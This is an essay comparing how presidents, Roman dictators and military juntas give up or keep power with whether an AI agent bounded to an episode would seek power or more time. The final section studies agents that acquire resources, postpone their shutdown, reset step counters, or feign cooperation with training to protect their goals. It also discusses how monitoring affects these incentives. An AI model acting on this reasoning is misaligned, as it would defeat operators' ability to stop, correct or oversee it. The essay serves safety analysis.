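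After that, the party that became the Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI) governed for about 70 years. Eleven of its presidents in a row served one six-year term each and left on schedule, the last in 2000, when the party lost the presidency. Elections took place throughout, but opponents accused the PRI of buying votes and controlling the media.

Leaving office was fairly attractive for a Mexican president. By custom he chose the party's next candidate, who was almost certain to win, and he could expect that successor to leave him alone. Each election opened the presidency and thousands of lower posts to ambitious politicians. When allies of Miguel Alemán suggested extending his presidency around 1950, former presidents opposed it, and he gave way.

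Mexico's term limit held even though the PRI had no serious challenger for most of these decades. This seems to contradict McKie's finding that presidents most often escape their limits where elections are least competitive. But competition inside the party may have protected the limit, as competition between parties does elsewhere. Legislators had no opposition president to fear, but they wanted insurance against being shut out by a president from their own party.

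That insurance lasts only as long as the president's rivals keep some power. China also had orderly handovers between party leaders in 2002 and 2012, under a two-term rule for the presidency. By 2018 Xi had removed many senior officials in an anti-corruption campaign, and few people remained who could have insisted on another handover.

### Rules about changing the rule

Constitution writers can make a term limit harder to amend, even though they can't create brave citizens or ambitious rivals. *Legalistic autocrats* (2025) examines one design choice, whether the two chambers of a legislature vote on amendments together or separately. It uses a new dataset of voting rules in countries that have become democracies since the 1970s.

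An amendment can pass in a joint vote of both chambers but fail if they vote separately. Suppose it needs two-thirds, and the president can count on 150 of 200 deputies and 25 of 50 senators. In a joint vote, the president has 175 of 250 votes, or 70 percent, and the amendment passes. In separate votes, it fails because the president is nine votes short in the senate. An amendment that wins two-thirds of each chamber also wins two-thirds of a joint vote, so with the same threshold, separate voting is never easier for the president.

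Separate votes also take more time. In Paraguay in 2017, a group of senators approved Horacio Cartes's amendment in a closed session, and protesters set fire to the congress building that night. The lower chamber voted almost four weeks later, after Cartes had given up, and rejected the amendment.

However, a difficult amendment procedure only stops presidents who try to amend the constitution. Dixon and Landau warn that very demanding rules may push presidents towards other routes, especially the courts. Daniel Ortega lacked the votes for an amendment in 2009, so he got judges to let him run again. A president can still evade a limit that is hard to amend if the court is easy to pack.

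One safeguard may depend on another. A court ruling, for example, may only work where the opposition is strong enough to make defying it dangerous. Some researchers therefore study safeguards in combination, using a method called qualitative comparative analysis. They record whether each case had certain conditions, such as an independent court or a strong opposition, and look for combinations that regularly occur with the same outcome. *Protecting presidential term limits from aspiring autocrats* (2026) applies the method to low- and middle-income countries to identify the institutions that matter most. With this method, though, the evidence for a combination may come from only a handful of countries, and the combination may accompany an outcome without causing it.

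Cassani and Tomini (2024), in *Time to go*, used the same method on sub-Saharan Africa. They distinguished compliance, where a president respects the limit, from enforcement, where others have to defend it. Democracy was decisive when a limit was threatened or likely to be. A country's earlier experience with limits, the legacy of its previous regimes and the strength of the opposition also mattered. The army's independence and foreign efforts to promote democracy mattered less.

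The result on foreign influence seems to conflict with Posner and Young's finding that presidents who depended more on aid were more likely to leave. Both could be true if donors have more effect on whether a president tries to stay than on whether the attempt succeeds. Democracy is also a broad condition that includes free elections, a free press and independent courts, so a constitution writer can't tell from the finding about democracy which of these to strengthen.

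A country's past could matter because people use it to judge what others will do. *Term-limit evasions and the non-compliance cycle* (Elkins, 2021) argues that leaders who revise or discard a constitution to escape a limit make the constitution less stable, which makes further violations more likely. Citizens who have watched two presidents rewrite the rule have less reason to expect their neighbours to defend it against a third. Mexico's long record of presidents leaving office had the opposite effect, because each departure made the next easier to predict.

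### Letting presidents come back

Dixon and Landau would rather change the president's incentives than build higher barriers. Parties usually obey constitutional rules because they expect to deal with one another again, and each gains from the other's restraint. A lifetime ban takes the president out of this relationship. A president who leaves is sure to lose power now, in return for a better reputation that may never come. Dixon and Landau call this the "end game" problem.

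Their solution is to ban consecutive terms but let a former president run again later. The prospect of returning makes leaving more valuable, so under the leader's decision rule, an attempt to stay needs a higher chance of success to be justified. The break also means that a former president has to campaign without the advantages of office, after voters have had time to discover that the country can manage without that person and other politicians in the party have built their own reputations.

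Chile fits the argument well. Michelle Bachelet left office in 2010 with very high approval, and voters elected her again in 2013. Her successor, Sebastián Piñera, and Uruguay's Tabaré Vázquez also left and later returned, and none of the three seriously tried to stay on.

But Chile and Uruguay are also strong democracies with independent courts and competitive elections, and their presidents might have obeyed a lifetime ban too. Elsewhere, presidents such as Bukele have broken consecutive limits even though they could have run again after a break. Mexico also fits the theory poorly. The version of its rule that allowed a return led to Obregón's attempt to regain office and a political crisis, while the lifetime ban held for the rest of the century. To isolate the effect of the rule, researchers would need to compare presidents with similar power in similar countries, and such pairs are hard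 to find.

Dixon and Landau accept that a president may use the break to rule through someone else, as Putin did. They propose attractive non-partisan roles for former presidents and rules against handing the office to relatives or close associates. Such rules would be much less clear than a limit on terms, because terms are easy to count but people can disagree for years about whether a new president is a puppet.

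Another proposal, which they consider promising but imperfect, is to apply any change to the limit only to future presidents. South Korea's constitution has such a rule. Politicians there often discuss replacing the single five-year term, but nobody has proposed giving the sitting president a second one. The amendments in Rwanda and Russia instead gave the incumbent extra years. A president who controls the amendment process might amend the protective rule first, although having to do so in public would make the purpose harder to disguise.

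### The Twenty-Second Amendment and talk of a third Trump term

*Can a US president run for a third term?* (Osborne, 2026) traces the history of the two-term custom, which was unwritten and so left more room for argument than a written rule. When Theodore Roosevelt ran again in 1912, he had completed most of William McKinley's term and served one of his own. He argued that the custom only ruled out a third term in a row.

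The Twenty-Second Amendment settled both points. Nobody may be elected president more than twice, consecutively or not, and a person who has served more than two years of someone else's term may be elected only once. *2 presidential terms, 41 states*, by the American ethics watchdog CREW, reports that 41 state legislatures ratified the amendment, though only 36 were needed.

Donald Trump won in 2016 and 2024, so the amendment bars him from being elected again. He told NBC News in March 2025 that he was "not joking" about a third term, though he thought it was too early to consider one. Later that year he told his cabinet that someone else would be the Republican candidate in 2028 and mentioned Vice President JD Vance and Secretary of State Marco Rubio.

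Trump returned to the subject in the summer of 2026. Roll Call's *Trump keeps 2028 door cracked, while calling law ‘very strong’* (2026) reports that he announced another candidacy at a press dinner on 24 July while wearing a "Trump 2028" cap. Some aides later said he was joking. On 11 August a reporter asked whether he was serious, and he replied, "I'd love to run, but the law is very strong." He did not answer when asked if that meant no. A few days later his social media account posted a picture of him in a similar cap, but he also told reporters that he would have only a few months to use the new White House ballroom before his term ended.

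In a podcast interview reported on 2 November, he again said he would love to run but called the amendment's language "very exacting", according to Free Press Journal's *'I'd Love To Run Again If I Had Chance'*. These acknowledgements make it harder for his supporters to claim later that the rule is unclear.

Talk of a third term can help a president who doesn't plan to seek one. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Third Term Ambitions Tested by Legal Experts* reports that the political scientist David Schultz thinks such talk keeps Trump at the centre of attention and stops people from treating him as a president on his way out. The law professor Michael Gerhardt told Roll Call that Trump was probably "just messing with people".

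The talk may also discourage rivals. Franklin Roosevelt refused to say before the 1940 election whether he would run, which kept other Democrats from organising campaigns, and they had little time left when he agreed to run. If Republicans who want the 2028 nomination also hold back, the people with the strongest personal interest in enforcing the limit will be less prepared to do it.

A formal change to the limit is very unlikely. It would need a two-thirds vote in both chambers of Congress and ratification by 38 of the 50 states, so any 13 states could block it. Steve Bannon, a former Trump strategist, has instead talked about finding "alternatives", and said in June 2026 that they would see what the definition of a term limit was.

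The gap scholars discuss most is that the Twenty-Second Amendment bars a two-term president from being "elected" again but does not expressly forbid him from serving again after someone else leaves office. In the version Trump discussed in a television interview, Vance would win the presidency and then resign so that Trump could take over, which would require Trump to be next in line. In 2008, the legal scholar Akhil Amar described a related scheme in which two allies swap the presidency and vice presidency through resignations and appointments. He calculated that one person could hold power this way for up to 16 years.

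James Sample, a professor of constitutional law, replies that the Twelfth Amendment closes the gap, because it bars anyone "constitutionally ineligible to the office of President" from becoming vice president. The dispute is over what "ineligible" means. If it covers everyone barred from being elected president, Trump can't be vice president either. If it covers only people barred from holding the office, such as those under 35, the gap remains open. Bruce Peabody and Scott Gant defended the narrower reading in 1999, but most constitutional scholars who have commented on Trump's case reject it.

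Even if the courts accepted the narrower reading, Vance would have to give up the presidency after winning it. Leaders elsewhere have rarely managed to control a stand-in, even though those stand-ins did not have to resign within days. The greater danger is that the scheme would make enforcement depend on interpreting the law rather than counting elections. Officials who would refuse to recognise a president who had won three elections might hesitate if lawyers disagreed about a succession.

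Dixon and Landau therefore regard the American limit as more vulnerable than its reputation suggests. Because amendment is so difficult, a determined president has more reason to seek help from judges. A recent case also shows that a clear rule can go unenforced. The Fourteenth Amendment bars people who took an oath to the constitution and then engaged in insurrection from holding office. Colorado's supreme court applied this to Trump before the 2024 election and ruled him off the state's ballot, as the MS NOW opinion article *There's no ambiguity* notes. The United States Supreme Court unanimously reversed the decision, holding that states may not enforce that section against candidates for federal office. It did not decide whether he had engaged in insurrection, and its ruling did not cover the Twenty-Second Amendment. If a two-term president tried to run again, state election officials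 would have to decide whether to print his name on the ballot, probably before any federal court had ruled on the question.

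## Do leaders appointed for a temporary task hand power back?

Some leaders take office to do one thing, such as winning a war or holding an election, and are meant to leave once they have done it. They resemble an AI agent built for a single task more closely than elected presidents do, because a president serves a fixed term with no single task to finish and can always find more to do.

Leaders appointed for a temporary task have a mixed record of handing power back. Rome had about 85 dictatorships between 501 and 202 BC, and none of the dictators is known to have seized the state. Between 2020 and 2023, soldiers took power in Mali, Chad, Guinea, Burkina Faso and Gabon. The coup leaders promised short transitions, but none of the five handed power to anyone else.

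### The Roman dictatorship

Rome divided its government among elected magistrates who served for a year and did not report to a common superior. This made it hard for one man to become king, but the government could be slow in a crisis. A dictator took charge of one problem.

In *Collections*, the historian Devereaux (2022) describes how Rome usually appointed a dictator. The Senate, which could only advise, recommended appointing one, and one of the two consuls then named someone other than himself. The appointment stated a task, usually "for the business to be done", which in practice meant a military campaign. Other dictators held elections while both consuls were away, or hammered a ritual nail into the temple of Jupiter. A dictator served until he had finished the task or six months had passed, whichever came first.

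Cincinnatus became famous for resigning as dictator after 15 days in 458 BC. Devereaux points out that other dictators also gave up their powers, and that only Cincinnatus's speed was unusual. Wilson's *Dictator*, a history of the office, treats giving up power as a regular stage of holding it.

The six-month limit mattered most when the task was unfinished. Quintus Fabius Maximus became dictator in 217 BC to fight Hannibal and wore the enemy down by avoiding pitched battles. Hannibal's army was still in Italy when the six months ended, but Fabius handed his troops to the consuls. The Romans abandoned his strategy the next year, which Devereaux blames for their crushing defeat at Cannae. Hamilton later feared that term limits would remove an able leader in an emergency.

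Roman dictators sometimes went beyond their task. According to the historian Livy, Lucius Manlius became dictator in 363 BC to hammer in a ritual nail, but he began raising troops for a war. The tribunes, officials who protected ordinary citizens, opposed him until he resigned, and one of them brought charges against him the next year.

The sources for all this are weak. According to a scholarly paper quoted by the blog Rad Geek People's Daily (2024), the office fell out of use at about the time of the earliest Roman historians, so almost none of them had seen it in operation. Livy wrote more than four centuries after Cincinnatus. His 15-day term may be legend, but historians would have found it hard to leave out a dictator who had made himself king.

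### What kept dictators within bounds

Devereaux argues that dictators stepped down because they lacked the means to take over. The other magistrates stayed in office and could refuse to cooperate with a dictator who overstayed his term. He could not make laws alone, and he had no authority over the tribunes. His soldiers were citizens who also voted in Rome's assemblies, and six months was too short to turn them into a personal army.

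A dictator also had little to gain by using up his six months. One who solved the crisis quickly and resigned kept a reputation for public spirit, which could help his later career. In terms of the decision rule for presidents, an attempt to stay had almost no chance of success, and the rewards for leaving were good.

Niccolò Machiavelli gave a similar explanation in the sixteenth century, in a chapter that NLNRAC reproduces as *The Dictatorial Authority Did Good, and Not Harm, to the Roman Republic*. He argued that a citizen needs great wealth and many supporters to seize power, and can get these only in a republic that is already corrupt.

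Legal historians put more weight on norms. *The Dictator's Trust* (2012) argues that moral and religious expectations restrained dictators as much as formal rules such as the six-month limit did. It identifies *fides*, the duty to honour the trust placed in a dictator, as the most important of these expectations. *Roman Dictatorship Emergency Government and the Limits of Legality* goes further and credits informal restraints rather than formal legal ones. The difference is partly one of labels, because Rome had no written constitution and the six-month limit was itself a custom.

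Manlius's own sense of duty evidently did not restrain him, and other officials had to. But they may have acted because they believed in the norm he was breaking, so the case doesn't show whether the norm or their enforcement of it mattered more.

### Sulla and Caesar

After 202 BC the Romans appointed no dictator for more than a century. Their wars were now far away, and they could send an ordinary commander with a larger army. Commands also grew longer. Lucius Cornelius Sulla had led the same army for about five years when he marched on Rome for the second time, in a civil war that began in 83 BC.

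By the time Sulla took the city, one consul was dead and the other had fled. In this situation the Romans customarily appointed a caretaker, the *interrex*, who held office for five days and could only arrange the election of new consuls. Sulla instead had the *interrex* propose a law making Sulla dictator. The assembly passed the law while Sulla's troops were killing thousands of his opponents.

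The law kept the old title but removed most of the restraints. Sulla could legislate alone, expel senators and ignore the tribunes, and his appointment had no time limit. His task of reforming the constitution had no clear point of completion, so only he could decide when it was done.

Sulla had an army and an open-ended task, but he resigned by 79 BC at the latest and retired from public life. Devereaux thinks that Sulla, though brutal, sincerely wanted to repair the republic. A leader in that position can therefore still leave if he wants something other than the office. But Sulla's resignation did not undo the precedent he had set.

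Julius Caesar became dictator in 49 BC, after nearly a decade commanding an army in Gaul. He held the office several times, took it for ten years in 46 BC, and became dictator for life early in 44 BC. According to Devereaux, many of his supporters in the Senate had probably hoped that he would eventually resign as Sulla had. The new title ended that hope, and a group of senators killed him within about two months. Mark Antony then had the dictatorship abolished and made accepting it punishable by death.

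### Caretakers who may not stand

Modern interim leaders often have to hold an election, a task that is easy to check. Many countries also bar them from standing as candidates, so that they don't organise an election they hope to win.

In 1996 Bangladesh adopted a system in which the government handed power to a non-party caretaker government before each election. The caretakers agreed in writing not to stand, and voting was to take place within 90 days of parliament's dissolution. The system worked in 1996 and 2001. In January 2007 the army backed a caretaker government that postponed the election, saying it first had to correct the voter rolls and fight corruption. It exceeded the 90-day limit and stayed almost two years, but it then held the election, in which its members did not stand, and left office.

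Two African interim presidents also obeyed a bar on running in the election to replace them. Michel Kafando took over in Burkina Faso after the 2014 uprising against Compaoré. The presidential guard detained him in September 2015, but protesters and the regular army forced it to back down, and he handed over to the elected president that December. Catherine Samba-Panza left office in the Central African Republic after an election in 2016.

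Jeanine Áñez became Bolivia's interim president in November 2019, after Evo Morales resigned, with the task of holding a new election. No rule barred her from standing in it, and in January 2020 she announced that she would. The vote was postponed from May to October because of the pandemic. The delay may have been justified, but her candidacy gave opponents reason to doubt it. She withdrew in September while trailing in the polls, and handed over power in November.

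Versteeg and colleagues counted how often elected presidents comply with term limits, but there seems to be no comparable count for interim leaders, and a handful of well-known cases can't establish a rate. Politicians also tend to choose caretakers who have no party or army behind them, so these leaders may step down because they are weak rather than because a rule bars them from staying.

### Five promised transitions

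| Country and leader | Promise | What happened | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mali, Assimi Goïta | Elections within 18 months of the 2020 coup, later by February 2024 | No election; a renewable five-year term from 2025 | In power in November |
| Chad, Mahamat Déby | Elections by October 2022, without standing himself | Two-year extension; stood and won in May 2024 | President in November |
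| Guinea, Mamadi Doumbouya | Civilian rule by the end of 2024, without standing himself | Stood and won in December 2025 | Sworn in as president in January |
| Burkina Faso, Ibrahim Traoré | Elections by mid-2024 | Transition extended by five years, to 2029 | In power in November |
| Gabon, Brice Oligui Nguema | Elections by August 2025 | Held them in April 2025, stood and won | Elected for seven years, to 2032 |

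In Mali, the government first delayed the February 2024 election for technical reasons. TRT World's *Mali parliament unanimously grants interim president renewable five-year term* reports that all 131 voting members of the transitional legislature approved Goïta's new term in 2025. He had appointed its members by decree, according to allAfrica's *Mali's Military Leader Is Consolidating Power. Why This Is Dangerous*, and a revision the same year removed a rule barring him from standing in a future election. In August 2026, six years after the coup, Journal du Mali's *Six ans après, ce que la transition a changé* (2026) found there was still no timetable for a return to elected institutions.

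Burkina Faso's rulers have gone further, dissolving the electoral commission in 2025 and all political parties in February 2026. Africanews' *AES : le Burkina Faso doit "oublier la démocratie", déclare Ibrahim Traore* (2026) quotes Traoré as saying in April that people must forget about democracy. In September he announced plans for a new constitution, according to Sahara Medias' *بوركينا فاسو.. تراوري يستعرض حصيلة 4 سنوات في السلطة*.

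Déby told the African Union that he would not run. As the 18 months ran out, a national forum that he had organised extended the transition, kept him as transitional president and let him stand for election (TRT World, *Former opposition leader named prime minister in Chad*). On the day the original period ended, protesters marched against the extension. Police and soldiers shot dead between 100 and 300 of them, according to the opposition and human rights groups (TRT World, *Chad votes on new constitution ahead of promised end of military rule*). Déby won the election with about 61 percent of the vote.

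In Guinea, a constitution approved in September 2025 let members of the junta run for president and kept out the main challengers. Vanguard's *Junta chief Doumboya elected Guinea president* (2025) reports that one challenger lived in exile and failed a residence rule, while two others were over a new age limit of 80. The junta's leader, Doumbouya, won with 86.72 percent of the vote.

Gabon's leader held the promised election four months ahead of schedule, but he stayed in power by winning it. The timetable set a deadline for the election and left him free to run, so it did not limit how long he could rule. Gabon, Chad and Guinea would all count as successes in a study of completed transitions, but as failures in a study of whether leaders left office.

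African Union law, through the African Charter on Democracy, Elections and Governance, bars people who take power unconstitutionally from standing in the election that restores order (The Eastleigh Voice, *How African countries are defying AU ban on coup leaders*). The Peace and Security Council had affirmed that the rule applied to Déby in Chad. Before the vote, the research group Amani Africa warned that failing to enforce the rule there would end it everywhere, as its director recalls (Dersso, 2025). According to CSIS's *Cementing Junta Rule*, the council did not put Chad on its agenda in the year before the election. Oligui Nguema and Doumbouya both stood for election the year after Chad's election.

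### Who decides that the task is finished?

Military leaders sometimes hand power back even when they have the force to keep it. Ely Ould Mohamed Vall took power in Mauritania in 2005, barred himself and his fellow officers from the next election, and handed over in 2007, ahead of his own two-year deadline. Salou Djibo, who led the 2010 coup against Niger's Mamadou Tandja, also barred members of the junta from standing and left after about 14 months.

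Doumbouya and Déby made similar promises and broke them, so a promise is weak evidence of what a leader will do. Outside pressure may have mattered more. Vall and Djibo governed countries that relied on Western aid, whereas Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger have since left the West African regional bloc and turned to Russia for military support. Two officers who left and five who stayed are too few to test this, and they are not a random sample.

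The wording of the task also matters. International IDEA's *Restoring Constitutional Order After Coups* (2026) describes constitutional reform as central to the transitions in Mali, Chad and Burkina Faso. Mali enacted its new constitution in July 2023, and Chad adopted one at the end of that year. The leaders of both countries stayed in power after completing a central part of what they had promised.

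Mali's rulers now justify the delay by citing the war against jihadists and separatists, according to allAfrica's *Mali*. This task has no obvious end, and the government decides whether it has been achieved. In April 2026 insurgents attacked several cities, killed the defence minister and then took Kidal in the north. Goïta took over the defence ministry himself and was still directing the army on 24 November, when he met his commanders, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Mali : Assimi Goïta réunit les chefs d'état-major et fixe ses priorités militaires* (2026). This serious failure gave him more power and another reason to postpone elections. He can stay in power without winning the war, though he surely doesn't want to lose it, since he could lose everything if defeated.

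Roman tasks could be just as vague. "The business to be done" is no clearer than "security", and the dictator himself usually judged when he had done it. The important difference was how the task and the time limit fitted together. A Roman dictator's tenure was

min(time the task takes, six months)

while the rulers of Mali and Burkina Faso have in effect claimed

max(time the task takes, time promised)

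A Roman dictator left office when his task was done or after six months, whichever came first. He would serve three weeks in a three-week war and six months in a five-year war, when somebody else would take over. Under the second rule, a leader leaves only when the promised term is over and the task is finished. A leader who promised 18 months would stay 18 months in the three-week war, five years in the five-year war, and indefinitely if the war never ended. A Roman who worked slowly could gain a few months at most. Under the second rule, once the 18 months are over, each further delay in finishing the task keeps the leader in office longer.

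The shorter limit works only if somebody can enforce it. Rome's tribunes kept their authority throughout a dictatorship, and the other magistrates usually stayed in office too, although Livy records that Cincinnatus made one consul resign in 458 BC. Kafando had few soldiers, and others rescued his transition when the presidential guard attacked it. In Mali and Burkina Faso, the rulers closed or took over the bodies that could have declared the transition finished. Burkina Faso's junta sets the date when its transition ends. In July 2026 the head of the African Union's commission was still asking the country to hold elections, but only at that point, according to *Burkina Faso : l'Union africaine exhorte à la tenue d'élections après la Transition* (Amoussou, 2026).

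Guinea-Bissau's army took power in November 2025 and adopted a charter with stricter terms. *Guinea-Bissau's transitional military adopts charter barring leaders from elections* (Dabo, 2025) reports that the charter limits the transition to 12 months and bars the interim president and prime minister from running in the election. The charter also lets the interim president choose the polling date.

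## Does an AI agent whose goals end with its episode have reason to seek power or more time?

An AI agent whose goals end with its episode can still have reason to seek power, if the episode is long enough for the power to help it achieve those goals. Whether it has reason to seek more time depends on whether its goal is tied to a fixed deadline or to whenever the agent stops. An agent whose goal is the best result by Friday gains nothing from running on Saturday, but one whose goal is as much reward as possible before it stops would gain from stopping later.

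### Power that pays off before the end

Suppose an agent can earn 1 unit a step for T steps. It could instead spend the first k steps gaining resources, earning nothing, and then earn m units a step for the rest of the episode. Gaining resources pays when

m(T − k) > T

which is the same as

T > mk / (m − 1)

If an agent needs 10 steps to gain resources that triple its output, gaining them raises its total output only in episodes longer than 15 steps. The earlier agent that could seize a second machine needs five hours to double its output (k = 5 hours, m = 2), so its break-even point is ten hours.

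| Output after gaining resources (k = 10) | Episode must be longer than |
|---|---|
| 1.1 times as high | 110 steps |
| 1.5 times | 30 steps |
| 3 times | 15 steps |
| 10 times | 11.1 steps |
| 100 times | 10.1 steps |

Even very productive resources are useful to such an agent only if the episode lasts longer than it takes to get them. In a later essay, Carlsmith lists an adequate time horizon among the conditions for AI systems to seek power. An agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task might benefit in principle from hacking into extra computers, but it may not have time. He expects the most dangerous kinds of power-seeking, which aim at very large amounts of resources, to require a fair amount of patience.

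A risk of failure raises the break-even point. If the attempt succeeds with probability p, and otherwise the operator stops the agent before it has earned anything, pm replaces m in the formula. With k = 10 and m = 3, an even chance of success raises the break-even point from 15 steps to 30. If the chance is one in three or less, no episode is long enough. Good monitoring can therefore protect against an agent that runs for a long time, but it has to stop a larger share of attempts when there is more to gain. If the resources multiplied output by ten, monitoring would have to stop nine attempts out of ten.

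Long episodes also leave time to gain resources more than once. Suppose each further 10 steps of effort triples output again. A second round then increases total output in episodes longer than 25 steps, and a third in episodes longer than 35. In an episode of 100 steps, the agent would do best to spend the first 90 steps gaining resources and only the last 10 on its task. No real resource could keep tripling output, and many tasks have a natural ceiling. An agent with 12 records to process needs only 12 steps and has no use for triple the capacity. But if more output is always better, a longer episode shifts the best plan from doing the task towards preparing for it.

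Carlsmith thinks many useful tasks are too short to reward large-scale power-seeking, but that some may be long enough, such as helping a company grow over five years or managing a retirement portfolio. The number of steps an agent can take matters as well as the number of hours it has. An agent that takes one step a minute takes 60 in an hour, and one ten times as fast takes 600. A one-hour limit that gave the slow agent no time to benefit from extra resources might give the fast one plenty, unless gaining them involves waiting for people or deliveries.

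*The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that agents with many different goals have an incentive to get around human control, but concedes that this applies only where their goals persist. The researcher Eric Drexler has proposed that advanced AI could consist of bounded services that carry no goals from one task to the next, and the argument would not apply to these. *The Veto Variable* replies that market pressure favours persistent agents. The paper may concede too much, since an agent whose goals end with its episode could still have the same incentive if the episode lasts for months.

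### A date, an ending or a finished task

Suppose an operator plans to stop an agent at step 100. The agent earns 1 unit a step, and it can spend 5 steps arranging for the operator to stop it at step 200 instead.

| The agent wants | If it accepts the end | If it postpones the end | Reason to postpone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most units by step 100 | 100 | 95 | None |
| The most units before it stops | 100 | 195 | Strong |
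| To finish a 120-unit task, at any time | Unfinished | Finished at step 125 | Until the task is done |

The agent with a fixed date loses 5 units by postponing its end, and nothing it does after step 100 makes up for the loss. If postponing lost it no units, it would get 100 either way and be indifferent, so it might accept the extra time.

An agent whose goal ends at a fixed date can still have reason to resist being stopped early. If the operator decided to stop it at step 50, the agent could use 5 steps to prevent this and finish with 95 units instead of 50. A fixed date also removes the reason to delay the end only if the agent can't move the date. If "step 100" means when a counter reads 100, and the agent can reset the counter, it has the same reason to interfere as an agent that wants the most units before it stops.

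Training may not distinguish between these two goals. If every training episode lasts exactly 100 steps and the agent can't change that, both goals produce the same behaviour and earn the same reward. To tell them apart, developers would have to include episodes in which the agent can postpone the end, and give it no reward for what it does in the extra time.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes a related experiment by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who used simple agents that moved around a grid and could lengthen the game by stepping on a button. They trained the agents to perform well in a game of any given length, but to choose between lengths at random. The agents came close to the best possible result on both counts. An agent like this has no preference for a longer run, so it lacks one common motive for resisting shutdown. But a company's computer network is far more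 complex than a grid with a few buttons, and an agent there might find ways to keep running that its developers never thought of.

The undated goal in the last row gives the agent a reason to stay until the task is done. If someone else will finish the task just as well, the agent has no reason to stay, unless it wants to be the one who finishes. But if it thinks its successor has only a 70 percent chance of finishing, staying could raise the chance to nearly 100 percent. The agent may also never be sure that the task is done. An agent that is 99 percent sure its proof is correct can always check again, and an undated goal gives it no reason to stop.

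A goal with no deadline can also lead an agent to act through others. Carlsmith imagines a model that has five minutes to solve a maths problem. If it cares only that somebody solves the problem eventually, it might spend the five minutes writing an impassioned letter to persuade the world to solve it within the next century.

An agent might even have reason to seek more time because its task is to shut down. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers an agent whose user wants it to switch itself off. Steps towards switching off are useful, so the agent may learn to value them for their own sake. It could then best satisfy what it has learned to value by staying on and taking such steps forever.

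### How training could produce longer goals

Developers may intend a model's goal to end with the episode but produce a model with a different goal. Carlsmith describes three ways a model trained on episodes could come to care about what happens afterwards.

A model might acquire the longer goal before it understands that it is in training. If it wants gold coins over all time but doesn't know that other episodes exist, the longer goal doesn't change what it does. Once it learns about them, it has a reason to scheme.

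The longer-term goal might also appear after the model understands its training. Carlsmith's example is a scientific AI whose goals keep changing until it wants to understand as much about the universe as it can. It realizes only then that cooperating with its training for now would serve that goal.

Finally, training might lengthen a goal because the longer version earns more reward. *Non-myopia stories*, another forum post, gives the example of an AI that developers reward for collecting stamps of any colour, but that has come to want only blue ones. If it cares only about today, it ignores other colours and scores badly. If it cared about blue stamps indefinitely, it might collect every colour during training to keep its goal from being changed, then pursue blue stamps later. This would raise its score, so training could push it towards the longer-term goal.

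An agent trained in episodes might still end up with goals that extend beyond them. Goals don't usually come with time limits. "Collect as many stamps as possible" is simpler than "collect as many stamps as possible before 11:59 pm today", and training may favour simpler goals. A model may also measure time differently from its developers, for instance in words produced or steps in a simulation. It might learn to finish within 100 clicks without learning any limit on clock time. Carlsmith adds that a model could start with a mix of impulses and settle on a long-term goal when it reflects on what it wants, as some people do.

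Developers can also reward long-term thinking without meaning to. *Non-myopia stories* describes a hypothetical programmer who scores each new software feature a model delivers by guessing how many users it will attract. The episode ends at delivery, but the model can raise its score by planning for user growth months ahead.

On the other hand, training penalises a goal that extends beyond the episode whenever pursuing it lowers the score. A model that writes a letter about its maths problem instead of solving it gets no reward. Developers can look for such goals, for example by offering a model fewer coins now in exchange for more after the episode, and correct it if it accepts. Carlsmith thinks this could work well if done before a model understands that it is in training. After that, a model with a long-term goal might turn the offer down to avoid correction.

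Carlsmith also doubts that training could easily turn a short-term goal into a long-term one to improve the model's score. Each small adjustment to the model has to improve the score by itself, and stretching its concern from one day to two might not change its behavior. He compares this to taking a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family and trying to make him care about the distant future by slightly adjusting the connections in his brain. He doesn't rule it out, since people have wrongly thought that gradual evolution couldn't produce an eye.

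A goal can also stay within the episode without an explicit deadline. A model's goal might be to give an honest answer, regardless of what the answer leads to. The argument from simplicity is weaker against such goals, which are about the act itself.

If these arguments are right, much depends on the training situations. A simple long-term goal can survive if the model never has to choose between reward now and results later, but is much less likely to survive if such choices are common. Carlsmith thinks that training on long tasks, such as making money for a company over a year, makes goals that outlast the episode more likely. Longer episodes would then increase the risk both by encouraging such goals and by giving an agent more time to benefit from power before the episode ends.

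### Is power useful for almost any goal?

Instrumental convergence is the idea that some aims serve almost any goal. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney asks what we could predict about an agent's choices if we knew that it had goals but not what they were. He treats power as the range of outcomes, and of probabilities for those outcomes, that the agent can bring about.

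Suppose one option leads to outcome A for certain, while another lets the agent choose between A and B. An agent with random goals is equally likely to prefer either outcome. If it prefers B, it takes the second option. If it prefers A, both options are equally good, and Tarsney assumes it picks at random. It therefore chooses the second option, which gives it more power, 75 percent of the time.

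Tarsney proves that an agent with random goals is always more likely than not to choose a position that offers everything another does and something more. If the added options widen its range in every direction, it is almost certain to choose them. Money and computing capacity come close to widening it that much, because they help with nearly anything. Survival usually does too, because a surviving agent can still do nothing but also has choices that a destroyed agent lacks.

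But many positions can't be ranked this way. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes, and one position lets an agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 25 percent, with the rest equally likely. An agent that only wants to avoid one disaster prefers the first position, while an agent that cares about only one outcome prefers the second, because its chance of getting that outcome is 25 percent instead of 11 percent. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power could predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. His results are most informative about agents that could get nearly absolute power, which would suit almost any goal, and much less informative about agents in a world with many strong rivals, where seeking power is risky and closes off other options.

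Tarsney's model has a sequence of choices but no measure of time, and the agent cares only about final outcomes. If those outcomes are states of the world when the episode ends, his results apply to power that the agent can use before then. If they include later events, an agent whose goals end with the episode doesn't have random goals in his sense, because we already know that it is indifferent between outcomes that differ only after the end. It therefore gains nothing from the extra options it would have by surviving past the end.

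Gaining nearly absolute power would probably take a long time. If so, a short horizon gives the most protection in the cases where Tarsney's results would otherwise be most worrying.

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, another philosopher, David Thorstad (2024), examines earlier mathematical results that treat time explicitly. In a 2015 model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, an agent moves resources between regions of a universe for a fixed number of steps and gives every step equal weight. It takes resources from a region it doesn't care about whenever they would serve its goals better elsewhere. The agent does this even though it can't postpone the last step, so a fixed end doesn't prevent it from taking resources.

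Thorstad replies that the result depends on how much the agent cares about each region, which its designers could influence. If they made it care most about the region where people live, it would move resources into that region.

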